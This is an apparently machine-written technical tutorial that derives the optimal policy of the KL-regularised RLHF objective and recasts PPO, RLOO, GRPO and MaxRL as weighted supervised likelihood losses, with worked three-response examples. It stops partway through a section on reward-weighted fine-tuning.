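# Direct alignment objectives as weighted supervised fine-tuning losses, and how they relate to PPO, GRPO and RLOO

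## The reward objective and the policy that maximises it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a numerical score, called a reward. The language model is then trained to produce answers with high rewards while keeping its output probabilities close to those it started with.

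The last step traditionally uses a policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO, RLOO or GRPO, in which the model repeatedly generates answers, receives rewards for them and adjusts its probabilities accordingly. Direct alignment methods instead fit the language model to preference or reward data with a supervised loss, like those used to train classifiers. The best known of these methods is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Both families start from the same objective, which has an exact solution.

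### Policies and likelihoods

A language model takes a prompt $x$ and generates a response $y$ one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over every response it could give. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a distribution a policy. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

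$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A response's log-likelihood is the natural log of its probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is 0.1 and its log-likelihood is −2.303.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats each token as a separate action and the text so far as the state. RLHF usually treats the whole response as one action that earns one reward and does not affect the next prompt, a setup that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares to a bandit problem. The derivations here also treat the whole response as one action.

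Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change a policy. It raises the log-likelihood of existing written responses, each with weight one, by minimising $-\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$. RLHF normally starts from an SFT model. The drawback of using SFT alone is that good demonstrations are hard to produce. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

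### Rewards from comparisons

To turn comparisons into numbers, RLHF assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that people choose between two responses with probabilities that depend on their rewards. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

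If one response leads another by one point in reward, people prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and a lead of two points raises this to 88%. The reward model is typically a language model with a single numerical output. Maximum likelihood training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

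The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward on a prompt. This is harmless because the best policy does not depend on that level either.

### KL divergence

The phrase "without moving far from where it started" needs a measure of distance between policies. RLHF uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

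$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \| q)$ is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same distribution. It is not symmetric, because it averages over samples from the first argument. For a policy $\pi$ in training and a target $\pi^*$, the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$, averages over the policy's samples, while the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi)$, averages over the target's.

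SFT minimises a forward KL. Lambert shows this by splitting the logarithm to write the divergence from the data distribution to $\pi$ as the sum of a constant independent of $\pi$ and the expected value of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. The second term is the SFT loss. Forward and reverse KL have the same minimiser if $\pi$ can match the target exactly, but may have different ones otherwise.

### The objective and its solution

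For each prompt, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and averages over prompts. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, usually the one that came out of SFT. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets how much reward a given departure from it must earn. Without the penalty the best policy would put all its probability on the single response with the highest reward, a failure that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward. With a learned reward there is a second danger, since the highest-scoring response may owe its score to an error in the reward model.

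The solution takes a few lines of algebra, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give in full. Start by writing the KL term as an average over the policy's samples and pulling out a factor of $-\beta$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}}\Big]$$

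The last expression would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values do not add up to 1. They add up to the normaliser

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

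Now replace $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ by $Z\pi^*$ in the formula for $J$:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero at $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative everywhere else, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximiser. The maximum value is $V^*(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$, the soft value of the prompt. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's outputs, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and proves uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective.

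The identity holds for every policy, not only the optimal one, as Zhang (2026) states in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. A policy's shortfall from the best achievable value is therefore exactly $\beta$ times its reverse KL from $\pi^*$, so maximising the regularised reward is the same problem as fitting $\pi$ to the known target $\pi^*$.

Putting $V^*$ in place of $Z$ makes the solution easier to read:

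$$\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{(r - V^*)/\beta}$$

*A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) uses a multi-step version of this form. Relative to the reference, the optimal policy gives more probability to responses with rewards above $V^*$ and less to those with rewards below it. Adding a constant to every reward on a prompt raises $V^*$ by the same amount, so the policy stays the same. This is why it does not matter that comparisons leave the constant undetermined.

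### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and let $\beta = 1$. The reference policy produces A most often and rarely produces C, which has the highest reward.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $r$ | $e^{r}$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r}$ | $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.215 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 2.718 | 1.087 | 0.467 |
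| C | 0.1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.318 |
| Sum | 1 | | | $Z$ = 2.326 | 1 |

The soft value is $V^* = \log 2.326 = 0.844$. B and C have rewards above this value and gain probability, while A loses more than half of its probability. B is the most likely response under $\pi^*$ even though C has a higher reward, because C's probability under the reference policy is too low. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 makes C the most likely response, with probabilities of 0.056, 0.332 and 0.612 for A, B and C. At $\beta = 2$, the probabilities are 0.349, 0.461 and 0.190.

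The identity is easy to check on a few policies.

| Policy | Mean reward | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $J(\pi)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi^*)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.244 |
| $\pi^*$ | 1.103 | 0.258 | 0.844 | 0 |
| Always C | 2.000 | 2.303 | −0.303 | 1.147 |

The last two columns add up to 0.844 in every row. The policy that always answers C earns the most reward but has the lowest objective value, below that of the untrained policy. Its reverse KL from $\pi^*$ is 1.147, while its forward KL is infinite because $\pi^*$ sometimes answers A or B and this policy never does.

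### The target as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Korbak and colleagues are credited with this reading for language models. The mathematics is older. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and traces the mathematics to earlier work on control as inference.

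Korbak and colleagues make the likelihood a real probability by assuming rewards of zero or less and introducing a yes-or-no event, "this response is optimal", with probability $e^{r}$. In the example, subtracting 2 from every reward meets this assumption without changing $\pi^*$. The three responses are then optimal with probabilities 0.135, 0.368 and 1. A sample from the reference policy is optimal with probability 0.315, and conditioning on that event gives 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318 again. Variational inference is the standard technique for approximating such a posterior. It adjusts a tractable distribution to raise a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. Here that lower bound is $J(\pi)$, which falls short of the true value by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$.

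Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, whereas methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. The identity does not settle this, because $J$ is the same function under either description and a policy-gradient algorithm is a valid way to maximise it.

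Korbak and colleagues usefully separate two kinds of failure. Training can fail to reach $\pi^*$, or $\pi^*$ can be a bad target because the reward is a poor proxy for what people want. No choice of loss can fix a bad target, and this second failure is a real possibility because human labels are noisy. They cite two RLHF projects whose annotators agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

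### Why the formula is not enough

Training is still necessary even though the solution is known, because computing the solution requires $Z$, a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{469}$ responses of length 100. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, remarks that nobody computes the maximiser by enumeration.

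$Z$ is an average over the reference policy, so one can estimate it by drawing responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and averaging $e^{r/\beta}$, but rare responses with high rewards can dominate that average. In the example at $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, response C contributes 99.98% of $Z$. A batch of ten reference samples has a 35% chance of containing no C, and its estimate of $Z$ is then too low by a factor of more than two thousand. A real model may give its best response a probability far below one in ten, which would make a batch of this size even more likely to miss it.

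Knowing $Z$ exactly would let us compute the probability of a given response under $\pi^*$, but it would not be enough to generate responses token by token. For that we want a network whose distribution is close to $\pi^*$. Such a network may not exist, because the derivation maximises over all distributions and a given architecture may be unable to represent $\pi^*$.

### On-policy and online

Training a network towards $\pi^*$ requires responses to train on. We write $\mu$ for the sampling policy, the model that produced these responses. Writers often conflate two distinctions that apply to this data.

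Training is on-policy if the responses come from the current policy ($\mu = \pi$) and off-policy if they come from any other source, such as an older checkpoint, a different model or a person. Training is online if it collects new responses as it goes, and offline if it uses a dataset completed beforehand. Zhao and colleagues separate the two distinctions this way, and *BPO* (2024), a paper on online preference training, treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning.

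The asynchronous systems that Zhang studies are both online and off-policy. Some machines generate responses with the last checkpoint they received while another machine keeps updating the model, so new data keep arriving but always lag behind the current policy. Training on a fixed dataset of samples from the starting model is offline, and it is on-policy only for the first gradient step. Lambert notes that people who work on preference tuning often call such data "on-policy" anyway.

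According to *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), the field has no agreed definition of "online", and some researchers class RLHF with a frozen reward model as offline. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) adds that an offline algorithm becomes effectively online if its data is continually refreshed. "Online" and "offline" therefore describe the supply of data more than the loss, since the same DPO loss can run on a fixed dataset or on newly generated responses.

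### Which losses lead to the target

If samples from $\pi^*$ were available, plain SFT on them would be enough, since the forward KL also reaches zero only at $\pi^*$. They are not available. What a practitioner has is responses from some $\mu$, along with rewards or comparisons, and one equation for each response, which comes from taking the logarithm of the solution:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x)$$

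A supervised loss can use this relation by weighting responses, by comparing two of them so that $V^*$ cancels, or by regressing one side on the other. Zhang proves that the regression loss is zero exactly at $\pi^*$ under two conditions: the training data must give some probability to every possible response, and the model must be able to represent $\pi^*$. No finite dataset of text comes close to meeting the first condition, and nobody can verify the second for a real network. Which supervised losses have $\pi^*$ as their minimum, and what must be true of the data, the reward and the model for training to reach it?

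## PPO, RLOO and GRPO as likelihood training with weights

PPO, RLOO and GRPO maximize the objective $J(\pi)$ by gradient ascent on responses the model has just generated. Each multiplies the log-likelihood of every response by a weight and differentiates the sum. SFT does the same with every weight equal to one, so the three algorithms differ from it, and from one another, mainly in how they set the weights.

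### The policy gradient

Take a single prompt, leave out the KL penalty for now, and write $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The expected reward is $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, in which only $\pi$ depends on $\theta$. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \sum_y r\, \nabla_\theta \pi = \sum_y \pi\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi\big]$$

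The last form is an average over the policy's own responses, so sampling can estimate it. Draw $K$ responses and average $r_i \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$ over them. The result is minus the gradient of a weighted SFT loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x), \qquad w_i = r_i$$

The weights are constants, so no gradient flows through them. This basic gradient estimator is called REINFORCE. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, implements the loss in two lines of code.

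The KL penalty adds one step. The objective is the average of $R = r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and $R$ itself depends on $\theta$, which produces an extra term $-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla \log \pi]$. That term is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla_\theta \log \pi] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The gradient of $J$ is therefore $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R\, \nabla \log \pi]$, with the penalised reward $R$ as the weight. At the optimal policy of the three-response example, $R$ equals the soft value $V^*$, 0.844, for each of A, B and C. Because the weights are equal, the expected gradient is zero, as it should be at a maximum.

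### Baselines

The same identity allows an algorithm to subtract a number $b$ from every reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi\big] - b \cdot 0$$

This holds for any $b$ that does not depend on the sampled response. Such a $b$ is called a baseline, and $R - b$ is called the advantage. Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient, but it can make individual estimates much less noisy.

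In the example, suppose that the policy is still $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and that the model has one adjustable score per response, which a softmax turns into probabilities. A single sample changes C's score by 0.9 times the sample's weight if the sample is C, and by −0.1 times the sample's weight otherwise.

| Weight | Sample is A | Sample is B | Sample is C | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
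| $r$ | 0 | −0.10 | 1.80 | 0.14 | 0.308 |
| $r - 0.6$ | 0.06 | −0.04 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 0.142 |
| $r + 5$ | −0.50 | −0.60 | 6.30 | 0.14 | 4.218 |

Subtracting the mean reward of 0.6 halves the variance. Adding 5 to every reward instead makes the variance thirty times as large as it is with the baseline. Comparisons don't determine the level of reward on each prompt, so a baseline for each prompt is almost necessary.

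### RLOO

RLOO stands for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. It samples $K$ responses to the same prompt and uses the mean reward of the others as the baseline for each one. The others' rewards add up to $K\bar{R} - R_i$, where $\bar{R}$ is the group mean, so

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(R_i - \bar{R})$$

Lambert notes that the estimator is exactly unbiased because the baseline for $y_i$ comes from independent samples. Subtracting the mean of the whole group breaks that independence, but this only multiplies the expected gradient by $(K-1)/K$. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that adjusting the learning rate can compensate for this factor.

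*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applies RLOO to RLHF, treating the whole response as one action and including the KL penalty in the reward, as in $R$ above.

For the group {A, B, C}, sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the penalty is zero and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The weights are −1.5, 0 and 1.5, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}[\log \pi(A) - \log \pi(C)]$. B gets no weight in this group, even though its reward is above the policy's average of 0.6, because the baseline estimates that average roughly, from only two other samples. In the group {A, A, B}, B would get a weight of 1. Averaged over all groups, the update changes the scores of A, B and C by −0.30, 0.16 and 0.14. B rises slightly more than C because it is sampled four times as often.

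### PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed PPO for simulated robots and video games. PPO was designed to take several gradient steps on each batch of data, which plain policy gradients handle badly. For a language model, PPO treats each token as an action. The reward for token $t$ is $-\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for that token, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Over the whole response, these rewards sum to the same $R$ that RLOO uses.

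PPO's baseline is a critic, a second network that predicts the reward still to come from the prompt and the text so far. Write $V_t$ for its prediction before token $t$, with a prediction of zero after the last token. The advantage of a token combines the critic's one-step errors:

$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

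At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the rewards from token $t$ onwards minus $V_t$, which acts as an ordinary baseline. Smaller values rely more on the critic, which reduces noise but introduces bias wherever the critic is wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased from 1 to 0. They attribute this to starting from a fine-tuned model, which already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens, so noise is less of a problem than it would be for an untrained network. The critic also takes a lot of memory, since it is usually about as large as the policy and brings the number of models in memory to four.

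The remaining part of PPO deals with reuse of the batch. The responses come from the sampling policy $\mu$, the model as it stood before the update, and after one gradient step $\pi$ and $\mu$ no longer agree. PPO therefore tracks the probability ratio of every token and maximises a clipped objective:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

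Since $\nabla \rho_t = \rho_t \nabla \log \pi$, a token's weight is $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ whenever the minimum picks the unclipped term. When it picks the clipped term and the ratio is outside the interval, the expression is a constant and the weight is zero. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes the weight the same way, as a product of a zero-or-one mask, the ratio and the advantage. The mask depends on the sign of the advantage:

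| | $\rho_t < 1-\epsilon$ | $1-\epsilon \le \rho_t \le 1+\epsilon$ | $\rho_t > 1+\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat{A}_t > 0$ | $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ | $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ | 0 |
| $\hat{A}_t < 0$ | 0 | $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ | $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ |

Clipping removes a token's weight only after its probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an initial probability of 0.5, a token with a positive advantage has zero weight above 0.6, and one with a negative advantage has zero weight below 0.4. A token whose probability has moved in the opposite direction keeps its weight, however far it has moved. Clipping does not strictly limit how far the policy can move, because the gradients of other tokens can push a probability past the boundary.

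If the three example responses are single tokens, C's weight becomes zero once its probability passes 0.12. At that rate, a 20% increase per batch, C would need seven batches to go from 0.1 to its optimal probability of 0.318.

The effect of clipping depends on how far the policy moves between batches. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty, though one badly failing task pulled the second average down. In the RLHF runs of Ahmadian and colleagues, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss, and removing it made no meaningful difference. On the first gradient step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so PPO is plain weighted likelihood training at that step.

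### GRPO

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a language model for mathematics. It keeps PPO's ratios and clipping but replaces the critic with a group of $K$ responses, as RLOO does:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{i,t}\Big], \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

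Every token of a response gets the same advantage. In the original experiments, each group had 64 responses. Training took one gradient step per batch, so the clipping had no effect.

For {A, B, C}, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/3} = 0.816$ and GRPO's weights are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The direction is the same as RLOO's for this group. But if every reward were ten times as large, RLOO's weights would also be ten times as large, while GRPO's would not change.

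Dividing by the length $|y_i|$ also changes the weights. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so the long answer loses less probability per token. Among right answers, short ones gain more per token. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this bias partly explains the growth in response length that many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. It proposes Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by both the length and the standard deviation. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the reward had levelled off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers. All five open-source PPO implementations that the study examined also divide by length, although PPO's formula does not.

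*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) likewise found that under GRPO's averaging, a small Qwen model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones. Part of that gap comes from problem difficulty, since hard problems need longer answers and lead to more errors. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* supports this with figures for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO. Its wrong answers were 1.65 times as long as its right ones, but the ratio was already 1.67 in the base model.

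DAPO, another common variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that all tokens in a group count equally. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on mathematics before other subjects, uses DAPO with different lower and upper clipping bounds. It also discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, since their centred rewards are all zero and provide no training signal for GRPO.

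### Where the KL penalty goes

PPO and RLOO put the penalty in the reward, so their expected updates vanish at $\pi^*$ if the advantages are unbiased. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss as a separate term. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token by $u - \log u - 1$, where $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. This estimate is never negative, and its expected value over samples from $\pi$ equals the divergence.

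Differentiating the KL estimate with the sampled tokens held fixed gives $(1-u)\nabla \log \pi$, so the penalty adds $\beta(u - 1)$ to each token's weight. The average of $(u-1)\nabla \log \pi$ over the policy is $\sum \pi_{\text{ref}} \nabla \log \pi$, which is the SFT gradient on the reference policy's output. So although the penalty estimates $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$, its average gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi)$.

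The two pulls are nearly equal while the policy is close to the reference, but they differ more as it moves away. In the example with $\beta = 1$ and no division by the standard deviation, updates of this kind settle at probabilities of 0.225, 0.327 and 0.448 for A, B and C. At these probabilities, $r + u - 1$ is 1.223 for every response, so all the advantages are zero. C is now the most likely response, whereas B is the most likely under $\pi^*$.

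Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ also changes the target. It rescales the reward term but not the penalty, so the update for each prompt has the same direction as if $\beta$ were replaced by $\beta\sigma$. The more a prompt's scores vary across responses, the stronger the penalty is relative to the reward, so GRPO does not maximise $J$ for any single $\beta$.

Many reasoning projects avoid the question by removing the KL penalty. Lambert reports that these penalties have become less common since training moved from learned rewards to answers that a program can check. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* justifies removing the penalty by arguing that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the policy moves, and that dropping the reference model saves memory. Without the penalty ($\beta = 0$), however, no single policy is best, because any policy that always answers correctly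 earns the maximum reward.

### Right or wrong answers

Suppose now that the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty, so that a prompt's expected reward is its success rate $p$. Let $\nabla_+$ be the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over right answers and $\nabla_-$ the average over wrong ones. The zero-mean identity says that $p\nabla_+ + (1-p)\nabla_- = 0$, and therefore

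$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\,\nabla_+ = p(1-p)\,(\nabla_+ - \nabla_-)$$

RLOO follows this gradient. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so its gradient has the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in place of $p(1-p)$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that, for large groups without clipping, GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, whereas RLOO maximises the average of $p$.

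Compared with RLOO, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always or hardly ever solves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, warns that such prompts get larger advantages than those with even odds, but this is true only of the rare answer in each group. The squares of GRPO's weights average exactly 1 in any group with both right and wrong answers, and its factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate, is still largest at $p = 0.5$. At a success rate of 1%, GRPO's factor is a fifth of its peak, while RLOO's is a twenty-fifth.

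*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes MaxRL, which weights prompts differently. It maximises $\log p$, as supervised learning would, where $p$ is the model's probability of answering correctly. The gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla p / p$, which equals $\nabla_+$, so MaxRL is plain SFT on the model's own correct answers, with every prompt counting equally. Relative to RLOO, it multiplies a prompt's gradient by $1/p$, which increases the weight of hard prompts but not easy ones.

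To estimate it, MaxRL divides by the number of right answers in the group instead of the group size. Subtracting the group's mean as well gives a weight of $(r_i - \bar{r})/\bar{r}$, so in code the change from GRPO is to divide by the mean where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For groups of eight, a right and a wrong answer receive these weights:

| Right answers in the group | RLOO | GRPO | MaxRL |
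|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 and −0.14 | 2.65 and −0.38 | 7.00 and −1.00 |
| 4 | 0.57 and −0.57 | 1.00 and −1.00 | 1.00 and −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.14 and −1.00 | 0.38 and −2.65 | 0.14 and −1.00 |

A group with no right answers contributes nothing, which limits how far MaxRL can favour hard prompts. Before the mean is subtracted, the average multiplier with $K$ samples is $(1-(1-p)^K)/p$. For $p = 0.01$ and 16 samples it is about 15, well short of $1/p = 100$. MaxRL's objective keeps the first $K$ terms of the series $\log p = -\sum_k (1-p)^k/k$. With one sample this is ordinary expected reward, and each further sample brings it closer to maximum likelihood, whereas in RLOO more samples only reduce the noise.

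The experiments favour MaxRL, most clearly when successes are rare or training is long. In a maze task with a million training mazes, MaxRL with 4 samples per prompt beat RLOO with 128. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them at about 30 passes. For Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks and better preserved the chance that at least one of many attempts is right. MaxRL as proposed needs right-or-wrong rewards, so it does not apply directly to the graded scores of a preference reward model.

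Evidence on dividing by the standard deviation is mixed. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend it as an adaptive step size. They prove, for a simplified policy with one right answer per prompt, that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward is at most proportional to the reward variance, $p(1-p)$, so longer steps are safe on prompts with little variance. In their experiments, the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model and made no clear difference at 7 billion. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.06 higher on average without it. The two results concern different tasks, and neither suggests that the choice determines whether training works.

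### Where the likeness to SFT ends

In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one trainer and one weighted likelihood loss for pretraining text, demonstrations and the model's own answers. Each right answer from the model gets a weight of $1/\bar{r}$, and each wrong answer gets zero. They describe REINFORCE and MaxRL as fitting the same target, the model's distribution over right answers, except that REINFORCE weights each prompt in proportion to its success rate.

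Even in that system, the model being trained generates the responses, so each update changes the data for the next, whereas SFT fits a fixed set of responses. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model with fine-tuning on correct answers from the current model. The two methods performed similarly early in training, when the models were still alike, but using the current model's answers worked clearly better later.

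Most of these algorithms also use negative weights, which SFT never does. A baseline contributes nothing to the expected gradient, so for a given prompt the negative weights reduce noise without changing the objective. In the same *DeepSeekMath* experiments, GRPO beat fine-tuning on newly sampled correct answers, but it also used graded rewards and weighted prompts differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of penalising wrong answers. On a single batch, however, a negatively weighted term can go to minus infinity as $\log \pi(y)$ falls, whereas SFT's loss can't go below zero.

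This is why the loss value is a poor measure of progress. Suppose that RLOO draws the group {B, B, C} from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The weights are −0.5, −0.5 and 1, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{3}[\log \pi(B) - \log \pi(C)]$, or 0.46 at the start. Now consider a policy that answers A with probability 0.999, C with probability 0.001 and B about one time in a billion. Its loss is −4.6, which would normally indicate a large improvement, but its mean reward has fallen from 0.6 to 0.002. The loss misses this because A was not in the batch, so the loss has no term for it. The gradient was correct only at the policy that produced the samples. OpenAI therefore advises practitioners to ignore the loss and watch the average reward.

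## Supervised fine-tuning weighted by reward

The gradients of PPO, RLOO and GRPO are correct only at the policy that produced the samples, so these algorithms have to keep generating new samples. A loss whose minimum is $\pi^*$ would allow training on a stored set of responses, and a lower loss would mean a better policy. SFT with suitable positive weights comes close to such a loss. One can derive the weights from the forward KL to $\pi^*$ or from a lower bound on the expected reward.

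### Importance sampling from the reference policy

Plain SFT on samples from $\pi^*$, with the loss $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log \pi]$, would minimise the forward KL. The available samples come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead. Importance sampling turns an average over one distribution into an average over another by multiplying each term by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log \pi] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}\, \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \log \pi = -\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z} \log \pi\Big]$$

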